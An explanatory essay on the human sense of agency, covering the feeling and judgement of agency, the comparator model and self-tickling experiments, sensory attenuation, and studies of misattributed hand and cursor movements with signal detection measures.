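# The sense of agency in people and knowledge of agency in machines

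## What the sense of agency is

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Even someone who switches on a lamp feels that she made the light come on, a feeling she does not have about rain starting outside. Psychologists have studied this experience in the laboratory for about thirty years, partly because some brain injuries and mental illnesses disturb it, and partly because healthy people judge what they control less reliably than one might expect.

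The experience is closely related to the fact of agency and the judgement of agency, but distinct from both. The fact of agency is who or what caused the light to come on, which an electrician could establish without asking the woman. The judgement of agency is the explicit verdict "I did that" or "I did not do that", which she would probably form only if someone called from the next room to ask who had turned the light on.

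Mariano, Kuster and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly this situation in *How aging shapes our sense of agency*. Thirty young adults and thirty older ones (average age just under 60) pressed a button, and a picture of a light bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. On other trials they kept still while an experimenter pressed their finger down onto the button. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they had produced the light. At the shortest delay, the young adults' ratings averaged 4.56 when they pressed the button themselves and 2.16 when the experimenter pressed their finger down. When they pressed it themselves, their average fell to 4.13 as the delay grew to 600 milliseconds, while the older adults averaged only about 3.85 at every delay. The ratings therefore differed between age groups, and with delay among the young adults, even though people had caused the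 light on all of these trials.

The lamp example is also ambiguous, because the woman controls both her finger and the light. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, call agency over the movement "narrow" and agency over the outside event "broad", and criticize most experiments for ignoring the difference and testing only the broad kind. A person can be sure of one and unsure of the other. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, give the example of a man in a firing squad where one rifle, by convention, holds a blank. He knows whether he pulled the trigger but may never know whether he shot the prisoner.

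### When the experience is wrong

People who press the button at a pedestrian crossing and then see the lights change tend to feel that they changed them. Often the button has no effect, but hardly anyone notices. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, cites a survey of crossings in New York where most of the buttons did nothing because timers controlled the lights.

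The opposite mistake, doing something without feeling that one did it, is harder to produce in healthy people. In an experiment that Moore describes, participants wore a glove and tapped a finger steadily while watching their hand on a screen with a delay. The experimenters told them that the picture might switch at any moment between their own hand and an experimenter's. Although it never switched, the participants' judgments alternated, and for part of the time they attributed their own taps to the experimenter.

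Both mistakes appeared in a single task in *The Feeling of Agency* (David, Stenzel and colleagues, 2011). Eleven participants used a joystick to steer a cursor towards a target. On half of the 160 trials, the joystick controlled the cursor. On the other half, the computer replayed one of the participant's own earlier movements, which the participant took to be the experimenter's. Participants recognised their own control on 91.3% of the trials where they had it, but identified only 54.1% of the replays correctly, so they took credit for nearly half of the movements they were not controlling. Only six of the eleven ever made the reverse error. Eleven people are too few for the exact rates to be reliable, and a replay of one's own movement is easy to mistake for the real one. Still, participants wrongly claimed control far more often than they wrongly denied it, and when in doubt they mostly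 credited themselves.

### Agency and ownership

The sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing a movement. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), distinguished it from the sense of ownership, which is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that my body is moving, whether or not I meant it to move. He used the case of a physician lifting a patient's arm. The patient has no doubt about whose arm it is and can feel it going up, but does not feel that he is raising it. Similarly, someone shoved from behind has a sense of ownership of the stumble but no sense of agency over it. In ordinary voluntary action, such as reaching for a cup, the two senses coincide and people don't notice two separate experiences, so the difference is easy to miss.

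When the physician moves the patient's arm, the patient is right that the arm is his and that someone else is moving it. Illness can also make people feel that a body part is theirs but that they aren't controlling its movement, even when nobody else is moving it. Moore quotes a patient with schizophrenia who described picking up a pen: "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them".

Philosophers dispute whether ownership is a feeling at all. José Luis Bermúdez holds that people have sensations of where their limbs are and how they move, and can judge the body to be their own, but have no additional feeling of "mineness". Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, concedes that there is no separate feeling but replies that none is needed, because bodily experience already presents the body as one's own before anyone makes a judgement about it. One can raise the same doubt about agency.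 It is not obvious that there is a feeling of having pressed the switch beyond the intention to press it, the felt movement of the finger and the sight of the light. Some philosophers suspect that the brain controls movement largely without any special experience.

### Feeling and judgement

The person at the crossing believes that she changed the lights, but she may have felt little and simply reasoned that pressing a button has an effect. Her error could be in her experience or in her judgement. In 2008 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and the philosophers Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen distinguished sharply between the two, and most later work has followed them.

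On their account, the feeling of agency comes first. It is an automatic sense of whether one is the agent, and it requires no concepts or thought about who acted. Moore describes it as a "background buzz" of control. It draws on signals tied to the movement: a copy of the command the brain sent to the muscles, a prediction of the movement's effects, sensations from the moving limb, and the sight of the hand. The brain weighs these signals against each other to produce the feeling, and no single one is decisive.

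The judgement of agency comes after the feeling and combines it with whatever else the person knows or believes, such as how the device works, who else is around, and what people would normally say in such a case. According to David and colleagues, the feeling only distinguishes a person's own events from all others, while the judgement can also identify whose the others are.

The two levels can conflict. Suppose the woman presses the lamp switch and a radio starts to play. She didn't expect music when she pressed the switch, so the sound should feel like somebody else's doing. But she is alone in the house, and the radio started at the moment she pressed, so she concludes that she set it off. Moore uses a similar example, an unexpected outcome for someone acting alone in a room, to show that people can conclude that they caused an event even when it did not feel like their doing.

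Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued that neither level could be explained by the comparator model, on which people register agency when predicted and actual feedback match. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replied that one of the clinical cases they had counted against the model supports it. The distinction between the levels does not depend on whether the model can explain them, and *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, a review from April 2026, still uses that distinction as its starting point.

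The judgement in the second step can be explicit without being a judgement about one's own mind. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022) found that noisier sensory information changed people's agency judgements, but not through metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. This makes it less certain that the judgement is a report on the feeling, made by looking inward and checking how strong the feeling is.

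The word "feeling" poses a bigger difficulty. The philosopher Glenn Carruthers notes that since 2008 "sense of agency" has widened to include judgements as well as feelings. Meanwhile, "feeling" has come to include processes that nobody need feel. For Moore, the feeling of agency is something people experience, but Bonicalzi and Haggard allow that it may never reach consciousness. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, define it as a registration. They point out that crickets, which probably have no concepts, can distinguish sensory events they produced themselves from events that came from outside. This is a good argument that telling self from other does not require concepts, but it doesn't settle whether the cricket experiences anything.

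*What makes us conscious of our own agency?* (2014) identifies the same gap in theories of human agency. According to the paper, standard theories list the mental representations and computations that cause the sense of agency, then treat the sense of agency as one more representation in the chain. Such a list could be complete and still not explain why the last representation is conscious. The human evidence is groundwork for the larger question of whether a machine that can tell what it did has anything that should be called a "sense" of agency.

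### A thin experience, and how to measure it

Psychologists often call the sense of agency "thin". Moore contrasts it with vision. Someone looking at a red door has a strong and stable experience that she can attend to for as long as she likes, whereas someone typing a letter is barely aware of being the one who types. She does notice when the screen freezes, the letters lag behind her fingers, or the cursor drifts on its own. A person who had just switched on a lamp would find it odd to wonder whether she did it. People rarely ask themselves this question in everyday life, though courts ask it when the answer is disputed.

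This may be why the subject has a patchy history. The French philosopher Maine de Biran seems to have been the first to discuss a specific experience of agency, early in the nineteenth century. According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, several German scholars tried later that century to explain why people can feel themselves making an effort. They thought the muscles and joints had no sense organs to send messages back, so they proposed that the feeling comes from the commands the brain sends out.

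The sense of agency became a research topic of its own through studies of patients. In 1991 Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described anarchic hand, in which damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes leaves a patient with a hand that responds to nearby objects with movements the patient experiences as involuntary. In the same decade the psychologist Chris Frith proposed that people with schizophrenia who believe that others control their thoughts or movements have lost part of the ability to monitor their own actions. Gallagher's distinction of 2000 owes much to Frith, whose patients still sensed that a movement or thought occurred in them but did not sense that they had produced it.

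To study the experience in healthy people, researchers need a way to measure it. With explicit measures, the experimenter asks participants about it directly. The experimenter may show a movement on a screen and ask whose it is, or ask how far the participant caused a tone or a light, as Mariano and colleagues did with their bulb. The advantage is that the question is about the thing the researcher wants to know. The drawbacks are those of self-report in general, but they matter more for such a faint experience. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. They may also work out afterwards what they must have done, a risk that *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021) lists as hindsight bias. Bonicalzi and Haggard add that people tend to claim actions that turned out well and disclaim those that turned out badly.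 Answering also requires a judgement, so explicit measures may miss the feeling of agency if it is something different.

With implicit measures, researchers ask about something that is supposed to vary with the sense of agency and infer agency from the answer. In the bulb experiment, participants also estimated the delay between the press and the light, because people tend to judge that interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, an effect called intentional binding. Participants have little reason to give a flattering answer when they are estimating milliseconds. Other researchers ask how loud a tone was or how strong a touch was, because people often perceive sensations they have produced themselves as weaker, an effect called sensory attenuation.

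Binding and attenuation measure perceived time and loudness, not agency itself. Bonicalzi and Haggard point out that someone could, in principle, show strong binding and yet report little control. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) tested whether the measures correlate. They had 78 people trigger tones with a key or listen to tones that a computer triggered, and collected binding, attenuation and direct ratings from each. The two implicit measures did not correlate significantly with each other or with the ratings. Dewey and Knoblich chose the sample size to detect correlations of about 0.3 or more, so they could have missed weaker ones, and attenuation appeared only in the participants who had done the timing task first. Even so, researchers need a reason to substitute one of these measures for another, and *Comparing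 Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, published in January 2026, still describes the matter as under discussion.

David and colleagues had hoped to find a bodily sign of the feeling of agency, so that they would not need to ask participants about it. They recorded skin conductance and heart rate during the joystick task, with usable data from nine people for each. Neither measure differed reliably between trials where participants controlled the cursor and trials where they did not. Participants' judgments were more clearly related to timing. The average gap between the start of a replayed movement and the start of their own was 0.24 seconds when they wrongly claimed the replay and 0.35 seconds when they correctly rejected it.

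## Why people cannot tickle themselves, and the comparator model

When someone is tickled, their breathing and facial expression change within about 300 milliseconds, and they laugh roughly 200 milliseconds later. People cannot produce this reaction by stroking their own skin, even with the same movement on the same spot. They still feel the touch, but it tickles much less. The usual explanation is that the nervous system predicts the touch a movement will cause and weakens the sensation accordingly. Psychologists later extended this explanation to the sense of agency in general, which produced the comparator model.

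### Stroking one's own palm through a robot

Self-tickling is hard to compare fairly with being tickled by someone else, because no two people stroke in quite the same way. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli*, solved this problem with two robots. Participants moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and the second robot reproduced the movement, drawing soft foam across their right palm. For comparison, a robot also made the same stroke without the participants' involvement. Participants consistently rated the strokes they had produced themselves as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant.

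The experimenters then made the foam lag behind the left hand by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. With no delay, this was equivalent to brushing one's right palm with a rod held in the left hand. *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports that tickliness rose progressively as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds. It describes no further increase, so a stroke that comes 200 milliseconds late may already be too late for the prediction to weaken it. The experimenters also rotated the direction of the foam's movement by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, a participant who pushed her left hand forwards would feel the foam move sideways across her palm. Tickliness again rose progressively, up to the full 90 degrees.

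In all of these conditions the left hand made the same movement and the right palm received the same stroke, but the strokes tickled least when they came at the time and in the direction that the left hand's movement would normally have produced. If moving one hand simply dulled touch on the other, every stroke should have felt equally weak. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert concluded that the nervous system predicts the touch quite precisely in time and space. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), a review of this research, gives the general rule that the sensation weakens less as the actual touch departs further from the predicted one.

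Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) point out in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* that none of the participants noticed the delays. The participants therefore can't have worked out that a late stroke ought to tickle more and answered accordingly. They also had no reason to doubt that they were moving the foam, even as it began to tickle. Ratings of tickliness are self-reports, but they seem to track a bodily reaction, since people who laugh sooner, louder and at a higher pitch when tickled also give higher ratings.

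### From motor command to error

This explanation builds on a much older idea from the study of vision. Whenever the eyes move, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, yet the room appears to stand still. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict the sweep and subtract it before anything reaches awareness. Physiologists use the term "reafference" for sensory input that results from one's own movement. According to the reafference principle, which von Holst and Mittelstaedt published in 1950, a nervous system can use its own motor commands to separate this input from input caused by the outside world. Blakemore and colleagues credit von Holst with the term "efference copy", for the copy of the motor command, and Roger Sperry with "corollary discharge", which originally meant the predicted sensory outcome.

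Suppose a woman at a computer wants to move a cursor to a target 10 centimetres to its right. Part of her motor system, the inverse model, converts this goal into a motor command. The command goes to the muscles of her arm, and an efference copy goes to another part, the forward model, which predicts what she should see and feel as a result. To do this it also needs the current state, meaning where her hand and the cursor are and how they are moving. The nervous system cannot observe this state directly, so it estimates it from earlier commands, predictions and feedback. Once she moves and the real feedback arrives, the comparison takes place:

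predicted feedback = f(current state, command copy)

error = actual feedback − predicted feedback

Here f is the forward model. Let the cursor start at (0, 0), with positions measured in centimetres to the right and centimetres upwards. The woman's command normally moves the cursor 10 centimetres to the right, so the predicted position is (10, 0). If nothing interferes, the cursor arrives at (10, 0) and the error is (10, 0) − (10, 0) = (0, 0). According to the comparator model, she registers the cursor's movement as her own.

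Now suppose that a programmer has secretly rotated the cursor's movements 30 degrees anticlockwise. She gives the same command from the same position, so the prediction is still (10, 0), but the cursor ends up at about (8.7, 5.0). The error is (−1.3, 5.0), which puts the cursor 5.2 centimetres from where it should be. Larger rotations produce larger errors:

| Rotation | Predicted position | Actual position | Error | Distance from prediction |
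|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 cm |
| 30° | (10, 0) | (8.7, 5.0) | (−1.3, 5.0) | 5.2 cm |
| 60° | (10, 0) | (5.0, 8.7) | (−5.0, 8.7) | 10.0 cm |
| 90° | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (−10, 10) | 14.1 cm |

These are the angles from the tickling experiment, where tickliness also increased with the rotation. A delay produces an error too. If the cursor should cover the 10 centimetres at a steady speed in half a second, a 100-millisecond delay leaves it 2 centimetres behind the prediction while it is moving, and a 200-millisecond delay leaves it 4 centimetres behind.

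Subtracting the predicted feedback from the actual feedback leaves the part the person did not cause. Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, give the example of someone writing between two narrow lines when a neighbour bumps into them. If the pen should have moved 5 millimetres but moved 12, the other 7 came from the bump.

The forward model also helps people control their movements. Before any feedback returns, the nervous system can compare the predicted result with the desired one and adjust the command, so a person can begin to correct a bad reach before she sees it go wrong. The sense of agency is supposed to depend on a later comparison, between the prediction and the feedback, and the two comparisons can give different results. A tennis player may know as she hits the ball that it will go into the net. When it does, she has missed her goal, but the result matches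 her prediction and the shot still feels like hers.

Forward models change with experience. Blakemore and colleagues use this to explain why many people who have lost an arm can at first move the "phantom" arm they still feel, but later lose the ability. On their account, commands to the missing arm still produce predictions of movement, and the person feels what is predicted. Because no arm moves, the predictions are repeatedly wrong, and the forward model gradually changes until it stops predicting movement. When patients then look into a mirror that shows the intact arm where the missing one would be, most soon feel able to move the phantom again, supposedly because the false visual feedback has retrained the forward model. The explanation fits these cases well, but it came after the observations, so they do not test the model.

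### Looking for the comparison in the brain

Blakemore and colleagues tried to find out where in the brain the prediction is made. Six volunteers each lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Their left palm was under a piece of foam attached to a rod. In one condition, they moved the rod with their right hand about twice a second to stroke their own palm. In another, the experimenter moved the rod from outside the scanner. In the other two, the volunteers either moved the rod without the foam touching their palm or lay still without being touched.

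The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active when the volunteers stroked themselves than when the experimenter stroked them. Part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, was less active during movements that produced a touch than during movements that did not. Cerebellar activity predicted activity in the somatosensory cortex when the volunteers stroked themselves, but not when the experimenter did. Blakemore and colleagues inferred that the cerebellum predicts the touch and supplies the signal that weakens the response to it.

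Animal and anatomical research makes this plausible. In cats, the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem that sends fibres into the cerebellum, contains cells that respond when something touches the cat but not when the cat causes a similar touch by moving. They also respond when a rung unexpectedly gives way as the cat walks along a horizontal ladder. According to Welniarz and colleagues, the wiring of the cerebellum allows a single output cell to combine the efference copy with sensory feedback, which is what a comparator would have to do.

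The scan is weaker evidence for a specific prediction than the robot experiment is. It had no condition in which volunteers moved their right hand while someone else stroked their left palm, so any movement might have reduced the response to touch. The somatosensory cortex was equally active whether or not the volunteers' own movement brushed the palm, which we would also expect if movement simply suppressed touch. The cerebellum did distinguish movements that produced a touch from those that did not, but the model does not easily explain this difference. The experimenters had told the volunteers when their movements would not produce a touch. If their forward models had used this information, the prediction would have matched the feedback in that condition too, and cerebellar activity should have been just as low. Forward models may learn from experience rather than from instructions, but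 the scan did not test this. The link between the cerebellum and the cortex is a correlation in six people, so it cannot establish that one influenced the other.

### Does attenuation measure agency?

If self-produced touch feels weaker because it matches a prediction about one's own action, researchers can use this sensory attenuation as an implicit measure of agency. For instance, they can have participants compare a self-produced tap with an external one and find the point at which the two feel equally strong. The stronger the self-produced tap has to be, the greater the attenuation. But researchers have proposed at least two other causes of attenuation, and it wouldn't measure agency if it came from those.

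One alternative explanation is that movement suppresses touch in general. A touch on a moving limb feels weaker than the same touch on a resting limb, whoever delivers it. This effect, called sensory gating, occurs in many species. If the attenuation of self-produced touch were only gating, it would show that a person was moving but not whether she had caused the touch. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* argues that the two effects are different and that researchers sometimes confuse them. Gating weakens any touch on a moving limb, while attenuation affects only self-produced touch and also occurs on a limb at rest. In the robot experiment, people moved one hand and felt the foam on the other.

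The same work also contains what is probably the best evidence that the prediction is specific, because it shows attenuation changing with practice. At first, a touch immediately after the participant's movement felt weaker than a baseline touch (p < 0.001), while one that came 100 milliseconds late did not differ from baseline (p = 0.90). After participants had made many movements in which the touch always came 100 milliseconds late, *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* found less attenuation of immediate touch and more attenuation of delayed touch. The loss of attenuation for immediate touch was detectable after 200 and 500 trials with the delay, but not after 50. Neither kind of touch now differed reliably from baseline, so participants had not completely switched from one prediction to the other. Still, a forward model that learns from its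 errors should shift attenuation towards the delayed touch with practice, and it is hard to see why a general suppression of touch during movement would do so.

Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson (2020) tested whether the prediction requires the motor command or could come from feeling the hand move. They compared active and passive movements of the right index finger, which triggered a touch on the left one. When participants moved the finger themselves, the touch felt weaker than an external touch. When the finger was moved passively, the touch felt just as strong as an external one, although participants could presumably feel the finger moving. Kilteni and colleagues concluded that attenuation requires the efference copy.

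In tickling studies, people find active self-tickling the least ticklish and being tickled by someone else the most. Passive self-tickling, in which the tickling hand moves without a command from its owner, falls in between. Feeling the hand move therefore seems to reduce ticklishness somewhat, even without an efference copy. Perhaps ticklishness depends on expectation in ways that the perceived strength of a touch does not. In both lines of research, active movement weakens the sensation more than passive movement does, but the findings differ on whether the motor command is strictly necessary.

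The other rival explanation is that the timing of the control stimulus is often less predictable. Someone who presses a key to produce a stimulus knows when it will come, while someone waiting for a computer to produce it often does not. Harrison, Mannion and Jack (2021) point to research in which external stimuli felt less intense and produced a smaller brain response when cues made their timing predictable. An experiment that compares a self-produced stimulus with an unannounced external one may therefore find attenuation that has nothing to do with agency. Researchers can reduce the problem by cueing the external stimulus, but the cue would have to make its timing as predictable as an action does.

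This objection is serious wherever the only comparison is between self-produced and unannounced stimuli. It has less force against the rotated strokes, because rotating the foam's direction of movement didn't make its timing any less predictable. It also has less force against the passive movement experiment, because the moving finger gave participants some warning of the touch, though perhaps less than their own command would have. For touch between a person's own hands, I expect most researchers would accept that a prediction based on the command partly explains why the touch feels weaker.

 

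Even so, attenuation may be a poor measure of agency. Dewey and Knoblich found that it did not correlate significantly with people's direct ratings of how much they had caused a tone. Welniarz and colleagues mention the suggestion that attenuation and intentional binding both reflect a process underlying the sense of agency. They also mention that both might instead come from how the brain generally combines evidence from several senses, in which case neither would be specific to agency. In the robot experiment, attenuation also varied with delays that participants did not notice, so measuring attenuation is not the same as measuring an experience.

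### What a match does not explain

The comparator model is meant to explain why people feel in control of their actions, but when an action goes as predicted, the error is zero, and it is unclear how a zero could produce a positive experience of control. People also still perceive the effects they cause. For example, someone who bakes a soufflé for its taste enjoys that taste even though she predicted it, and she enjoys it more for having succeeded.

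One answer is that people ordinarily have no positive experience of agency. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) explains that, on comparator accounts, agency is the default and people notice it mainly when something goes wrong. This fits the observation that the sense of agency is thin. It also means that the model explains how people lose the sense of agency, but explains little about what they have the rest of the time.

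The motor system can evidently detect a mismatch and correct for it without the person noticing. Blakemore and colleagues describe experiments in which a target jumped while people were reaching for it. In one, participants adjusted their reach without noticing the jump. In another, participants became aware of the jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hand had begun to correct. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that people become aware of a discrepancy only when it is large, but say the exact threshold is unknown.

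Another problem is that the comparison cannot happen until feedback arrives, so the model implies that the sense of agency over an outcome comes only after the outcome. Wenke and colleagues, whose experiment Chambon and colleagues review, found an influence that begins earlier. Participants pressed a left or right key according to the direction of an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before this arrow, the experimenters flashed another one, pointing the same way or the opposite way, too briefly for participants to see it consciously. Participants reported more control over the colours when the two arrows pointed the same way, although the colours were equally predictable in both cases.

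Chambon and Haggard changed the timing so that agreement between the arrows made responses slower and less accurate. Participants still reported more control when the arrows agreed, which ruled out the explanation that they had simply noticed themselves responding faster. The ease of choosing an action therefore seems to affect how much control people feel, independently of how quickly they act or how well the outcome matches a prediction. The participants' actual control was the same throughout, so the difference was an illusion. In Wenke's version at least, they gave their ratings at the end of each block, so the result concerns their judgements of agency and only indirectly what they felt at the moment of acting. But a model that compares only predicted and actual outcomes still cannot explain the difference in ratings.

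A match between prediction and feedback is also not enough for the judgement "I did that". If someone else took over the cursor and happened to move it exactly where and when the woman had meant to, the error would be zero even though she had caused nothing. The error measures only how far the feedback departs from the prediction. The judgement of who acted also draws on what the person knows and believes, a step that Welniarz and colleagues place in areas at the front of the brain. When the cursor ends up 5 centimetres off course, the woman may conclude that the mouse is broken, that a colleague is playing a trick on her, or that her own hand slipped. The error is the same in all three cases, so she needs other knowledge to tell them apart.

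## Judging whether a seen movement is one's own

In everyday action, the hand movement people see matches the one they feel. Experimenters can use a mirror or a computer to create a mismatch, then ask people what they think they did. This research goes back to an experiment that the Danish psychologist Torsten Ingemann Nielsen published in 1963.

### Someone else's hand

In *Fremmedhånd-eksperimentet, kropsskema og kropsbillede*, Brøsted (2002) describes Nielsen's apparatus and repeats the experiment. The participant sits in a dark room, puts one hand into a large box and looks down into it through a funnel. The box contains a sheet of paper with a straight line printed on it. She wears a white glove and has to trace the line with a small pencil during the two seconds that a lamp lights the box. She does not know that the box also contains a mirror. She sees her own hand when the mirror is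 down, but when the experimenter tips it up to 45 degrees, she sees the experimenter's hand, in a matching glove, drawing on an identical sheet. The experimenter deliberately draws to the left or right of the printed line.

Brøsted had tested 24 people when he wrote, four of them women in treatment for bulimia. Each drew eight lines and saw their own hand only for the third. After the first line, they laughed and said they had drawn it crookedly because their concentration had slipped, they were nervous, or they had lost control of the hand. After the second, some still blamed their own clumsiness, while others suspected the paper, the gloves, a magnet or a mirror trick. When they saw their own hand on the third line, most said they were getting the hang of it.

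One woman reported feeling her hand go straight while she saw it go sideways. She trusted what she felt, concluded that the experimenter was cheating, and said of the crooked line, "I didn't do that!" Another described herself and her hand as two separate beings, with the hand doing what it wanted while she looked on. A third did not move at all. She left her pencil at the start of the line, watched the other hand draw, and said it was as if she hadn't been drawing, "but I was!" Brøsted takes her report to support Nielsen's conclusion that sight generally dominates the felt movement of the limb.

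Brøsted calls his analysis unfinished, and a handful of striking remarks can't show how common each reaction is. The mistake is also fairly reasonable, because the participants could see only one hand, it wore the right glove, and it moved when they had agreed to move. People can make a similar mistake about their own speech. Veillette (2025), in *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, describes research in which people spoke one word and heard themselves say another. They often didn't notice, and when the experimenters asked them to repeat themselves, they sometimes repeated the word they had heard.

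### Correcting a line without noticing

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) showed people their own movement in a distorted form, whereas Nielsen's participants saw a movement that was not theirs. Participants drew lines straight ahead on a graphic tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line from a computer screen in its place. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so participants had to move their hand at an angle in the opposite direction to make the line appear to go straight ahead. For a 20-centimetre line tilted by 10 degrees, the hand would have to end up about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

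Participants consistently made this correction. But when Fourneret and Jeannerod asked them after each trial which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen misjudged the direction. To test whether participants knew where their hand had gone but couldn't put it into words, a second session had them draw the direction with their eyes closed. They did no better. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

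Like the people who adjusted their reach to a jumping target, the participants corrected an error that they could not report. They had drawn every line themselves, and Fourneret and Jeannerod asked about the direction of the hand, not about authorship, so the result does not show that they lost track of who was drawing.

Later experimenters asked participants more directly whether the movement on the screen was their own. *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier experiments accepted feedback as theirs when it deviated by up to 6.5 to 15 degrees or lagged by up to 150 to 200 milliseconds, and that some neurological and psychiatric patients accepted larger deviations. In the paper's own experiment, participants steered a cursor to a target either with a joystick or by leaning with their whole body, while the computer turned the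 cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. They accepted about 90% of the undistorted movements as their own. The angle at which they accepted half of the distorted ones averaged 27 degrees for the hand and 22 degrees for leaning. These thresholds are high and varied a great deal between people. People with a high threshold for one kind of movement also tended to have a high threshold for the other (r = 0.71), which suggests that the same process monitors both.

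The threshold was lower when people walked towards a target in virtual reality. *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* reports a mean threshold of 14.7 degrees. Participants accepted 95.7% of undistorted movements and only 6.0% of those turned by 30 degrees. How well people detect deviations also depends on the task. Fasola and colleagues found that participants missed more deviations when the correction took them towards the middle than when it took them outwards.

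A threshold is hard to interpret on its own. Someone may accept a movement that is 20 degrees off as her own because she can't detect the deviation, or because she detects it and attributes it to her own clumsiness. Fasola and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the participants whose answers changed most sharply with the angle also had the lowest thresholds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements about faint stimuli, offers a more direct way to distinguish the two explanations.

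### Hits, false alarms and bias

The method needs some trials in which the participant controls the movement on the screen and others in which she doesn't. After each trial she makes a judgement of agency by saying "mine" or "not mine". Saying "mine" is a hit if she controlled the movement and a false alarm if she didn't.

The theory assumes that each trial gives her some amount of evidence, such as how closely the movement she sees follows the one she is making. On average there is more evidence on trials she controls, but it varies, and the two kinds of trial overlap. She says "mine" whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of her criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

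d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. If d′ is zero, the person can't tell the two kinds of trial apart. If c is negative, she tends to answer "mine".

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 movements that they controlled and 100 that they did not. Both say "mine" 100 times. Anna is right about 90 of her own movements and claims only 10 of the others, whereas Ben is right about 60 of his own and claims 40 of the others. Anyone who counted only their claims would conclude that they had the same sense of agency. Clara, in the last row, claims movements more freely than either:

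| | Hits | False alarms | Times "mine" | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Clara | 98 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 128 | 84% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

Clara makes more mistakes than Anna, yet she distinguishes the two kinds of trial just as well. She needs less evidence to say "mine". By the same formulas, the participants in David and colleagues' joystick task had a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.6. They could therefore tell their own movements from the replays fairly well, though they tended to claim control.

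This bias is often called an illusion of control, and many psychologists have attributed it to an inflated belief in one's own powers. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, tested a different explanation. Forty-eight people turned one hand in a circle, out of their sight, while a dot circled on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half the computer replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants knew both kinds were equally common. They said they controlled the dot on 88% of the trials where they did and on 36% of those where they didn't.

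Participants more often claimed control over replays that happened to resemble what their hand was doing at the time. Yon and colleagues then compared two models of the decision. In one, the answer depended only on how well the dot matched the hand. The other also gave the answer "I was in control" an initial advantage. False alarm rates simulated from the first model accounted for about 66.5% of the differences between people in bias, and adding those from the second raised this only to 66.9%. So people may claim control they lack partly because they are good at noticing matches and some matches occur by chance.

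The result is limited, because a separate simulation that used only each participant's response to the match between dot and hand produced a lean towards "mine" less than a third as large as the real one. Yon and colleagues also present their work as a proof of concept, and people have little reason to be vain about a dot on a screen. The result still shows that c is not a pure measure of wishful thinking, since its formula treats all replays alike, although some look much more like the participant's own movement than others.

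Distorted lines and cursors are harder to classify under this scheme than replays. A participant who says that a cursor running 20 degrees off course wasn't hers is right if she means that it didn't go where her hand went, but wrong if she means that she wasn't moving it, since it moved only when she did.

### Finding the object one controls

Another way to test people is to put several moving objects on a screen and ask them to find the one they control. Since one of the objects must be theirs, a general tendency to say "mine" doesn't help them. With four objects, someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

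In *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2014) had participants partly control one of several on-screen agents competing for the same goal. Afterwards, participants said which agent was theirs, how sure they were, and how much control they had had. Kumar and Srinivasan concluded that the sense of agency depends on control at more than one level, with control over reaching the goal at a higher level than moment-to-moment control of the movement.

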